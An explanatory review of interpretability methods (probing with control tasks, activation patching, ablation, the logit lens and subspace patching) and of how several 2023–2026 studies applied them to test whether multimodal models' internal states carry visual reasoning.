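# Testing whether internal trajectories carry visual reasoning in multimodal models

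## What is being claimed, and how probing, patching and ablation test it

Multimodal AI models work with more than one kind of data, most often text together with images or video. Some answer questions about a picture in words, while others generate pictures or video. Between input and output, every model passes through a long series of internal states, each a large array of numbers. Researchers often say that this series is the model's visual reasoning. Whether they are right matters to anyone who hopes to check how a model reached an answer by reading its states, or to correct the answer by editing them.

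An internal trajectory is an ordered sequence of a model's states. Visual reasoning means working out something from an image that recognition alone doesn't provide. For example, a model can name a cup in a photograph by recognising it, but it has to work out that the cup stands to the left of the plate, or which corridor leads out of a maze.

The evidence comes mainly from three kinds of experiment. In probing, researchers train a small predictor, called a probe, to read a chosen quantity from the states. In activation patching, they copy states from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes. In ablation, they remove states or overwrite them with something uninformative. Most of what researchers know about how these methods go wrong comes from text-only language models, so much of the history below concerns grammar and names rather than pictures.

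### How a picture becomes an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. To handle pictures, developers add an image encoder, a network that typically divides the picture into small squares and produces a vector for each. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) divides VLMs into two families by how the language model accesses these vectors. In projection-based models, a projection layer converts the encoder's vectors into the format of word tokens, and these image tokens join the question in a single sequence. In cross-attention models, the image vectors stay outside the sequence, and special layers retrieve information from them.

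Because VLMs take in images differently, an experimenter has to know where the image enters a model before replacing it. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) needed model-specific adapters to run the same patching experiment on five VLMs. Qwen3-VL places the visual vectors directly in the sequence, LLaVA and InternVL3 use a learned projector, and Llama-3.2-Vision takes in the image through cross-attention in 8 of its 40 layers.

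The sequence passes through a stack of layers, between 28 and 48 in those five models. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which lets each position in the sequence collect information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position on its own. Both parts add their output to a running total, called the residual stream, instead of overwriting what came before. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) defines the residual stream at a given layer as the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. Information that enters early can therefore reach the last layer even if nothing in between uses it.

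At the end, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. If the question is whether the cup is left or right of the plate, the logit for "left" minus the logit for "right" measures how strongly the model favors "left" over "right". Patching studies commonly use this logit difference to measure the output.

### Four kinds of trajectory and three claims

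The states across layers are one kind of trajectory. Some VLMs add another, made of latent visual tokens, which are continuous hidden states that the model feeds back to itself as intermediate "visual" steps in place of words. Other models draw actual images while working on a problem, then take those images as input. Diffusion models generate pictures and video by turning random noise into a finished result over repeated passes called denoising steps. Each step also yields a clean-sample estimate, the model's current prediction of the finished picture or video.

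For any of these, the claim that the trajectory is the reasoning can mean several things. It can mean that the states contain the information, so that the right instrument could recover from them that the cup is on the left. It can mean that the output depends on the states, so that changing them would change the answer. Or it can mean that the states compute something that was not already available, so that the model works out the relation along the trajectory instead of carrying a result it had at the start.

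Some of these claims can be true while others are false. In many VLMs, the image tokens stay in the sequence while the model generates its latent tokens, so the answer can draw on the image tokens directly. This direct route is a bypass, and it means the latent tokens may contain the relation perfectly while the answer hardly depends on them. In a model without a bypass, the answer may depend entirely on a late state that contains the relation but only stores what earlier layers computed.

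Information counts as "available" here when a simple decoder can extract it from the model's states. Those states are a function of the image and the question, plus random noise in some models, so they cannot hold more information about the exit of a maze than the picture does. But that information can become easier to extract along a trajectory. A claim of new computation is therefore always relative to a decoder. For example, a linear probe might fail to find the exit in the image tokens but succeed twenty layers later.

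### Probing and its controls

A probing experiment on spatial relations would go as follows.

1. Collect images for which the true relation is known, and label each one.
2. Run the model on every image and save the state h at one chosen point, such as the last token position after layer 15.
3. Train a probe on part of the data while the model's own weights stay fixed. The usual choice is a linear probe, which predicts the label from softmax(Ah + b), where training sets the matrix A and the vector b.
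4. Report the probe's accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training.

When probing for visual reasoning, it helps to hold out whole combinations of objects, not just individual images. Otherwise a probe may score well because cups usually stand to the left of plates in the training photographs.

High accuracy supports the claim that the states contain the information, but the probe may have computed it itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in the input. This is a problem for testing visual reasoning. For example, the pixels of a maze determine its solution, so a large enough probe could solve the maze on its own, and researchers would wrongly attribute the solution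 to the model.

Their remedy was the control task. They took a task such as part-of-speech tagging, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, and kept that tag fixed wherever the word occurred. Nothing about grammar helps with such a task. A probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

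A linear probe on the language model ELMo tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate, at 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

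Trajectory studies rely on comparing layers, and selectivity also changed that comparison. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes it easier for the probe to memorise. Changes in probe accuracy across layers may therefore track how easy memorisation is at each layer.

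*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argued that control tasks of this design are close to trivial, because a lookup table with no learned parameters is the optimal solution.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity does not cleanly separate the two. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still used control tasks for part-of-speech tags, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe. A control task for images could give each pair of objects a random label, fixed across all pictures, to measure how much accuracy a probe gains from information about which objects are present.

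A second control replaces the model instead of the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper ran a similar test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. A simple probe predicted with better than trivial accuracy whether a review was positive, using the states this network produced for 300 film-review sentences. The probe could do this because a random network's states still carry a lot of information about the input words, and words predict sentiment. A random VLM's states would likewise carry some information about where the dark pixels are.

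The paper proposes running the same analysis on randomised networks and counting only effects that exceed that baseline. For probing, this removed some false discoveries and substantially shrank the measured effects. The paper also suggests randomising only one block of the network, which is directly relevant to the claim of new computation. If a probe decodes "left of" equally well after layers 10 to 15 whether their weights are trained or random, then training those layers did not make the relation easier to decode.

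None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting information about it from the model's internal states. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes on what remained until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the edited states. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

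Deleting fine-grained part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while deleting random directions cut it only to 56.5%, so the model evidently used that information. A probe found markers of where a phrase begins with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the same answer, yet deleting those markers left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy.

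The random comparison weakens one of the positive results. For syntactic dependency labels, deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions reduced accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues count dependency information as important for word prediction, but deleting that many directions at random would have caused most of the drop. Their method also removes only what a linear probe can find and tests only what happens after the point of deletion. They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

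### Patching, ablation and mediation

Activation patching tests whether a model's answer depends on an internal activation by replacing that activation. It needs two inputs that lead to different answers, for example a photograph with the cup on the left (the clean input) and an edited version with the cup on the right (the corrupted input).

1. Run the model on the clean input and save its states. This is the donor run.
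2. Run the model on the corrupted input, but overwrite the states under test with the saved ones. This is the target run.
3. Let the rest of the model carry on from there and record the logit difference.
4. Compare the result with what the model gives on each input when nobody intervenes.

The comparison usually takes the form of a normalised effect:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

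A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean output. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which uses a close variant of this scale, notes that scores can fall outside that range.

Patching can also copy corrupted states into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Copying clean states into a corrupted run ("denoising") shows whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted states into a clean run ("noising") shows whether the clean ones were necessary to maintain it. These terms are unrelated to the denoising steps of diffusion models.

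Ablation asks only what breaks. The researcher chooses what to put in place of the original state, and there are four common choices:

- **Zeros.** This is simple, but a state of all zeros has no special meaning to a network and may be one it never produces.
- **The mean** of that state over a dataset. This erases what varies from input to input and keeps what all inputs share.
- **Noise.** Results depend on the amount. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than one well-known experiment used, a model could still recover the right completion.
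- **A resampled state**, taken from the model's run on some other input. This amounts to patching from a corrupted donor.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between matched inputs rather than using the cruder ablations in most situations, because patching lets the researcher vary one property and hold the others fixed.

The theory of causal mediation puts all of this into one notation. Let X be the image, Z the internal trajectory and Y the output. The image can affect the output through the trajectory, X → Z → Y, or by a bypass, X → Y. The expression do(Z = z′) means that the experimenter forces Z to take the value z′, whatever the image would have produced. Write Z(x) for the trajectory that image x produces by itself. With a clean image x₁ and a corrupted image x₀, the quantities are:

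total effect = Y(x₁) − Y(x₀)

indirect effect = Y(x₀, do(Z = Z(x₁))) − Y(x₀)

direct effect = Y(x₁, do(Z = Z(x₀))) − Y(x₀)

The normalised patching effect is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, and Liu and colleagues report their patching scores this way. Ablation sets the state Z to zero, written do(Z = 0), or replaces it with a mean, noise or a resampled state.

What a patch can reveal depends on how the two inputs differ. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates the states that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that deal with the language. It is harder to vary one thing at a time in images. Liu and colleagues added enough noise to all the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, which removes the cup and the plate as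 well as the relation between them. Wang and colleagues argue that such corruption can also produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data and yield misleading attributions. They edited only the region that the question concerned, discarded about 10% of the edits after inspection, and kept only cases in which the model answered the original image correctly and the edited one incorrectly. This takes more work and limits the conclusions to questions the model can already answer, but it comes much closer to testing a relation.

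*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) shows how much the choice of donor run matters. Thube took states from runs in which LLaVA-1.5 correctly rejected an absurd statement about an image and copied them into runs in which it accepted one. This corrected about 23% of the errors. Thube included sensible controls, patching from random donors and patching a run into itself, which should change nothing. But the donor and target runs used the same image with different statements, so the patch carried over a difference in text. Every donor run ended in "false", which was also the correct answer in every target run, so the patch may have transferred only the final answer and no visual information. Thube also reports the strongest effects in cross-attention layers, which LLaVA-1.5 does not have, so the reported location is hard to interpret.

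Patching results also depend on how the output is measured. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL during factual recall and scored the same experiment with two metrics. The last token of the subject stood out by a ratio of 4.33 when scored by probability, but only 1.22 when scored by logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference because components add to logits directly, while probabilities respond to them exponentially. However, they warn that a patch that damages the model can also improve the logit difference by lowering the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

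### A worked example

A model with two numbers inside is enough to show how the tests can disagree. Let the true relation be +1 when the cup is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The model has a latent path z and a direct path d, both of which equal the true relation on every image. Its output is

logit = 0.1z + 2d,

and it answers "left" when the logit is positive. A probe on z is perfect. The clean run, with the cup on the left, gives 2.1, and the corrupted run gives −2.1, so the total effect is 4.2.

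Patching z from the clean run into the corrupted one changes the logit to 0.1 − 2 = −1.9, which recovers 0.2 out of 4.2, or about 5%. Patching d instead recovers 4.0 out of 4.2, or about 95%. The states on the latent path fully encode the relation, but the output barely depends on them. If the logit stands for log-odds, the same patch of z recovers about 3% when measured in probability, and 0% when measured by how often the answer flips.

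Ablation of the clean run gives the following results.

| Intervention | Logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | Correct |
| z set to zero | 2.0 | Correct |
| z resampled from a random image | 2.1 or 1.9 | Always correct |
| d set to zero | 0.1 | Correct |
| d resampled from a random image | 2.1 or −1.9 | Correct half the time |

In the fourth row, d is blocked, but the model still answers every question correctly because the tiny contribution of z has the right sign. This shows that z is good enough to answer from when d contributes nothing. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the latent path carries the reasoning, or that the direct path is dispensable. In normal operation d also contributes, and a wrong value of d overrides z every time. Resampling d reveals this because it can replace d's signal with one that contradicts z, whereas zeroing d only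 removes the signal.

In a second model, z and d are each 0 or 1, and the output is max(z, d). When both are 1, setting z to 0 changes nothing because d keeps the output at 1, so the latent path would look irrelevant under ablation. When both are 0, patching in z = 1 raises the output to 1, a normalised effect of 100%. Both measurements are correct, because z is sufficient but not necessary for an output of 1. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR gate and contrast it with an AND gate, where the output needs both parts. In an AND gate, restoring one part does nothing, but breaking one part destroys the behaviour. A single patching number doesn't show which case applies unless the direction of the patch is also given.

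Neither model shows whether the latent path computes anything new. The example stipulates that z equals the true relation, so every figure above would be the same whether the path worked out that relation or copied it from elsewhere. Patching is especially likely to hide this difference because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a state taken from a late layer of the donor run already depends on clean versions of everything before it. Patching the last state of a trajectory may therefore restore the whole answer even if all the computation took place upstream. To test for computation, a researcher has to examine what goes into the trajectory, by applying the same probe to earlier states or by cutting the routes through which a finished result could arrive.

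### Backup components

Real models have versions of the max(z, d) case, and some are harder to deal with because the second path can be inactive until the first one fails. Some attention heads in language models do little on a task until an experimenter disables the heads that normally perform it, and then they take over much of the work. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023. According to Heimersheim and Nanda's summary of that work, the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost contribution. The remaining 0.3 is usually enough to notice, but a researcher who treated it as the original component's full contribution would understate that contribution by a factor of about three.

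*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats redundancy as the deeper problem for causal methods. When several pathways are each sufficient for a behaviour, incompatible explanations of it can all pass the test. Better statistics do not help, so the paper recommends more targeted interventions.

One such intervention is patching components in groups, which Liu and colleagues tried on VLMs. They restored each component of a pathway separately, then all of them together, and divided the size of the joint effect by the sum of the individual sizes. If the components contributed independently, the ratio would be 1. In the max(z, d) model it is 0.5, because each path alone restores the full effect and both together restore no more. Across the five VLMs, two pathways, and both correct and incorrect answers, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 0.69, with a mean of 0.32. The questions only asked whether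 an object was present, which is recognition by the definition used here. Still, this much redundancy makes a null result from ablating one component of a VLM weak evidence that the component does not matter.

### States that the model never produces

Both patching and ablation assume that the model's reaction to an inserted state is evidence of how it normally works. This assumption is doubtful when the model would never reach that state by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that interventions commonly produce such states. In their simplest example, all natural states of some class lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of a state at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of a state at (0, r) gives a patched state at (r, r). This is about 1.41r from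 the centre and so outside the circle, although both coordinates come from natural states. They also measured divergence from natural states in three widely used intervention methods on language models.

The unnatural part of a state is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, but harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this happens. States of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and states of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. It outputs zero for all four natural states. A common way to turn a B into an A is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first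 B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network classifies the altered state as A, but its score comes entirely from a unit that no natural A state activates.

An experimenter who saw only the output would count this as a success. The result supports the claim that the intervention can control the answer, but not the claim that the model normally gets its answer that way. Claims about visual reasoning are almost always of the second kind. Grant and colleagues also showed that an extra training penalty can keep patched states closer to natural ones, but noted that a smaller distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways are absent.

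### The dispute over subspace patching

The best-known case of a hidden pathway started an argument that ran from 2023 and that later work has only partly settled. It concerns patches that replace a single direction within a state and leave the rest alone. Researchers want such patches because a state holds many things at once, and a direction that stood for "left of" would be a far more precise finding than a whole layer. For a direction v of length one, the patched state is

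target state + (p_donor − p_target) v,

where p is the projection of each state onto v, that is, how far the state extends in that direction. A popular method, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds v by training: it adjusts the direction until patching along it changes the output in the desired way.

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along a direction can produce the expected output without changing the part of the network that normally determines it. In their toy network, an input x produces three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output therefore equals x, because of the third number. The first number is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero in practice but would affect the output if something activated it. Patching from an input of 5 into an input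 of 1, along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would for an input of 5, even though the third number is unchanged. This happens because the first number differs between the two inputs, and patching along the mixed direction uses that difference to change the second number, which affects the output.

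They then found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to someone not yet named. The right completion is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, and patching its whole state did not push the model towards the wrong name. Yet a single direction that DAS found within that state reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights cannot read, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The output weights cannot read at least three quarters of the dimensions in that state, so there are many disconnected directions. By contrast, a direction that DAS found in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same removal. They regard this direction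 as faithful to the model's computation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion", partly by arguing that good directions also fail the removal test. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction of the third number in the toy network faithful, yet part of it also has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues calculate that with that part removed, the patch from 5 into 1 yields 1.8 instead of 5.

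This calculation depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length one, and rescaling the remaining part to that length makes the patch give 5 again. The same procedure also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. The toy example therefore supports neither side on the removal test, because a network with a single output has only one readable direction that can remain.

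Their other arguments hold up better. Patching the direction in GPT-2's MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the method found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the logits by nearly half is significant even if it rarely flips the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also argue that a network's states will generally vary naturally in directions that later layers cannot read, because of geometry rather than any error. Makelov and colleagues concede something similar about their toy network, where a change of coordinates can make the illusory direction the faithful one.

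Neither side had a model whose true mechanism was known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such models by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained language models. They designed the pathways to stay inactive on every test prompt and activate only when an intervention pushed later states beyond their natural range. By switching a pathway off, they could tell whether each of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on that pathway to succeed.

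When DAS was trained on a gendered-pronoun task with the more visible kinds of planted pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes went through them. On subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. As Makelov and colleagues had warned, an optimiser that searches for any direction that works will often use a shortcut if one exists. Measuring the patched state's distance from natural states did not expose the problem. On the pronoun task, successes through a planted pathway were closer to natural states than genuine successes were. It worked better to hold later units to the ranges they show in natural runs and check whether the decision survived. But this test mostly failed when the planted pathway kept each unit within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural.

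The results for unmodified models mostly favour Wu and colleagues. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including whole-state patching, relied on units outside their natural range. Liu and Chen also barred DAS from using the single strongest direction in Pythia-6.9B and the direction it had originally found. DAS still succeeded fairly often, and none of 2,232 successes relied on out-of-range units, which fits the view that the real signal spreads over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the restricted search's successes on subject-verb agreement did rely on such units. The check would also have missed nearly all pathways that stay within normal ranges, so the low figures are only partly reassuring.

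In work on visual reasoning, copying a whole latent token or layer from one natural run to another carries less of this risk than using optimisation to search for a direction that represents "left of". A high success rate from such a search may reflect the search as much as the model. A latent token copied between runs on two different images may still form a combination of token and context that the model has never processed. Liu and Chen tested only text models of up to 7 billion parameters, on short templated sentences.

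## Answers readable in middle layers that do not reach the output

When a VLM answers a question about a picture wrongly, researchers can sometimes still read the right answer from its middle layers. This suggests that a model's states can contain an answer without influencing the output. Three studies from 2026 tested this with patching and reached different conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which states they copied and which runs they copied them from.

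### The logit lens

The usual instrument is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the conversion from states to logits, which a model normally performs only after the last layer, and applies it earlier. For a state h from a middle layer, it computes

softmax(W · norm(h)),

where norm is the model's final normalisation step and W is the matrix that turns a state into one logit per token. If "yes" has the highest probability after layer 15, researchers describe "yes" as the model's leading answer at that layer.

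The lens needs no training, so it can't learn the task by itself as a probe can. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that using the lens amounts to setting the contributions of all remaining layers to zero. If a middle layer represents information in a different form from the last layer, the lens will misread it. On the language models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

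Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average output diverged from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by less than 0.01 bits. Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction for each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also finds the logit lens's top predictions in early layers hard to trust.

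Even an accurate readout would be weak evidence of what the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the leading token, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a leading token.

### Readable answers in wrong responses

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, applied the lens to the errors of three VLMs on the adversarial questions in POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a picture. The correct answer to half of these questions is "yes". The other half ask about absent objects that often occur alongside the ones present, such as skis in a snowboarding scene (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026, *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*).

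Zhang collected 200 errors from each model and counted an error as "encoded" if the correct answer was the lens's top token after at least one layer in a chosen range. Zhang then patched states from other runs into the runs that had produced errors and counted how many answers became correct.

| Model | Layers searched | Errors with the correct answer readable | Answers corrected by patching a layer |
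|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12–24 of 32 | 74.5% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10–21 of 28 | 91.0% | 0 of 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6–26 of 28 | 68.5% | At most 1 of 50 |

Zhang concludes that the middle layers encode the correct answer in most errors but that this signal has no causal effect on the output. Both claims have problems.

A lens that always returned "yes" would have shown the correct answer in 74% of LLaVA's 200 errors, almost the same as the 74.5% for the actual lens. In 148 of the errors, LLaVA missed an object that was present, so the correct answer was "yes", and the lens showed "yes" at some middle layer in all 148. The other 52 errors were false alarms, for which the correct answer was "no". The lens showed the correct answer in 149 errors overall, so it showed a correct "no" in only one.

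One of Zhang's interventions fits this explanation too. Adding the lens's logits from layer 12 to LLaVA's final logits corrected 122 of 142 "encoded" misses and none of 51 false alarms. A constant push towards "yes" would also correct misses but not false alarms, though Zhang presents the contrast as evidence that the error categories are real. The intervention even corrected 6 of the 7 misses in which the lens had not shown the right answer.

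Jayakumar and Thilak give a reason to expect such a bias in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They compared its final logits for the lowercase tokens "yes" and "no", which the model never produced in that position. The "yes" logit was higher on 76% of the adversarial questions, although the model answered "yes" on only 45%. To rule out a constant "yes", a researcher would have to check how often the lens also shows "yes" in the middle layers when the model correctly answers "no".

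The figures for the other two models, Qwen and InternVL3, conflict. Zhang reports that the lens showed the correct "no" in fewer than 5% of false alarms for every combination of model and benchmark. Given how many of the models' errors were missed objects, the overall rate could be at most about 80% for Qwen and 45% for InternVL3, but the reported rates are 91.0% and 68.5%.

The label "encoded but disconnected" also depends on a doubtful assumption about LLaVA's default answer. Zhang uses the label for errors that go against the model's default, and calls errors in the default direction "prior override". LLaVA's default is supposedly "yes", but most of its errors in Zhang's sample were wrong "no" answers (misses), and Jayakumar and Thilak also counted more misses (326) than false alarms (182). If the default is "no", Zhang's definitions would move all 148 misses in the sample to "prior override".

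### Donors that carry the wrong answer

The patching experiment has a more basic flaw. Zhang used only donors that the model had answered correctly and whose true answer differed from the target's. Zhang did this to rule out what the paper calls an answer transplant, in which a donor with the right answer imposes it on the target run.

On a yes/no question, this rule guarantees that the donor carries the answer the model already gives by mistake. Suppose a photograph contains a chair, but the model answers "no" when asked whether it does. The donor must then be a picture and question for which the model correctly answered "no". The patched answer will be "no" whether or not the copied state controls the output, so a result of 0 corrections out of 50 cannot favour either hypothesis.

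The same design would give zero even at the last position of the last layer, where the state alone determines the answer. No realistic third answer complicates this, at least for LLaVA, which answered "Yes" or "No" to all 9,000 questions in Jayakumar and Thilak's tests. In the appendix, Zhang repeats the reason for excluding answer transplants but does not address what the remaining donors carry.

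A small numerical example shows what the experiment could have detected. Let the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" equal z + d, where z is the signal in the middle layers, which affects the output by construction, and d is everything else. In the run with the wrong answer, z = 1 and d = −2, so the total is −1 and the answer is "no". A donor run that answered "no" has z = −1, and patching that value in gives a total of −3. The answer is still "no", so a count of corrected answers misses the effect, even though the logit difference has fallen by 2.

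Measuring the logit difference would therefore have made Zhang's experiment informative. Allowing donors with the same true answer would help little, because if the target's middle layers already contain "yes", copying in another "yes" barely changes them. Starting from runs that the model answers correctly would work better. With z = 1 and d = 0.5, the total is 1.5 and the answer is "yes". Patching in z = −1 lowers the total to −0.5 and changes the answer to "no", which would not happen if z had no effect on the output.

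The choice of positions weakened the test further. Zhang patched the start-of-sequence token, the last image token and the last token of the question, one at a time. In these language models, each position's state depends only on that position and earlier ones. The start token comes before both the picture and the question, so its state is the same in every run and copying it changes nothing. The last image token is one of hundreds, so only the patch at the end of the question had a realistic chance of changing the answer.

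Zhang also patched individual attention heads. In Qwen, this corrected no answers. The paper reports 12,600 patched runs, but the factors it lists (21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs) multiply to 100,800. The size of the search matters little because these runs used the same pairing.

One exception was head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3. Patching it corrected 13 of 50 answers, and 16 of 50 in a second sample, where patching a neighbouring head corrected none. Zhang takes this as evidence that the method can find causal heads where they exist. But the donor runs had ended in the wrong answer, so the corrections can't be a transfer of the donor's answer. Replacing the head's output with random noise of the same size corrected 7 of 50 answers, a borderline difference from the real donor (p = 0.056), and replacing it with zeros corrected 5. The head evidently influences the output, and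 some of the corrections may come from disrupting what it normally contributes.

There is direct evidence that InternVL3's layers do influence its answers to these questions. In noise-based patching experiments, Liu and colleagues tested the same model on the same adversarial questions and measured the logit difference. They found that restoring certain components, mostly in the middle and late layers, supported correct answers. Setting the outputs of these components to zero reduced accuracy to chance in all five models they tested. Scaling down a different set of components cut hallucinated objects by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points.

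On questions that the model had answered wrongly, restoring the components that normally support correct answers pushed the output towards the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues infer that these components come to carry the model's bias. But part of the reversal follows from the method. The clean run on those questions had ended in the wrong answer, so restoring any influential part of that run should push the output towards the same answer.

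### Patching one position or the whole sequence

Questions with more than two possible answers avoid the pairing problem, because the donor can carry an answer that the target run did not give. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar colours, such as a blue banana. A model asked for the colour can answer "blue" from the image or "yellow" from prior knowledge.

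In tests of ten VLMs on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, the logit lens showed the image's colour overtaking the object's usual colour between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. The image's colour was still ahead at the final layer in 58% of cases for InternVL2 and in up to 96% for other models.

To find out whether the models had failed to perceive the image, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained linear probes on seven of them. A tenth of the way through the layers, the probes reached an AUC above 0.86 (AUC measures how well a probe separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probes' confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to follow the image or its prior knowledge. This supports the claim that the failing runs still contained the visual information. They acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute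 labels would test more directly whether the states contain the colour itself or something correlated with it.

They then patched nine of the models at one layer each, chosen from the lens results, using 100 pictures per model. The donor run used a normal yellow banana and the target run a blue one. Copying only the last token's state changed the answer from the image's colour to the usual colour in 0–1% of cases. Copying the full sequence's states did so in 60–84% of all cases, and in 79–94% of the cases where the model had originally followed the image.

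The contrast is less informative than it looks, because the high figure follows almost entirely from the method. Later layers work only from the states they receive. If the question is the same and every position holds the donor's state, the first token of the answer must match the donor run's, whichever layer is patched. Full-sequence patching therefore confirms that the picture affects the answer but does not show that the chosen layer has a special role. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the unchanged answers reflect redundancy across layers. A simpler explanation is that some donor runs did not themselves give the expected colour.

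When the sequence was split, copying only the image tokens changed 51–84% of answers, while copying only the text tokens changed 0–2%. In seven of the nine models, the image-only patch came within two percentage points of the full patch. The gap was larger in Qwen2-VL (57% against 82%) and InternVL2 (51% against 63%). At the chosen layer, the colour still reached the answer mainly through the image tokens. This also explains why patching the last token failed, since later layers could read "blue" from the image tokens again after the patch.

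None of the 900 patched cases changed in the opposite direction, from the usual colour to the one in the picture. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe this as confirming that the effect occurs in only one direction. But every donor run showed an object in its usual colour, so no donor could supply "blue". To test the other direction, they would have had to copy states from the run with the blue banana into the run with the yellow one.

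### Patching in both directions

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, did patch both ways, but they kept the recoloured picture fixed and changed the question. One version asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was, and the other asked what colour a strawberry usually is. The second question was much harder. The five models answered it correctly only 18–56% of the time, often giving the colour in the picture instead. The patching used only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 per model.

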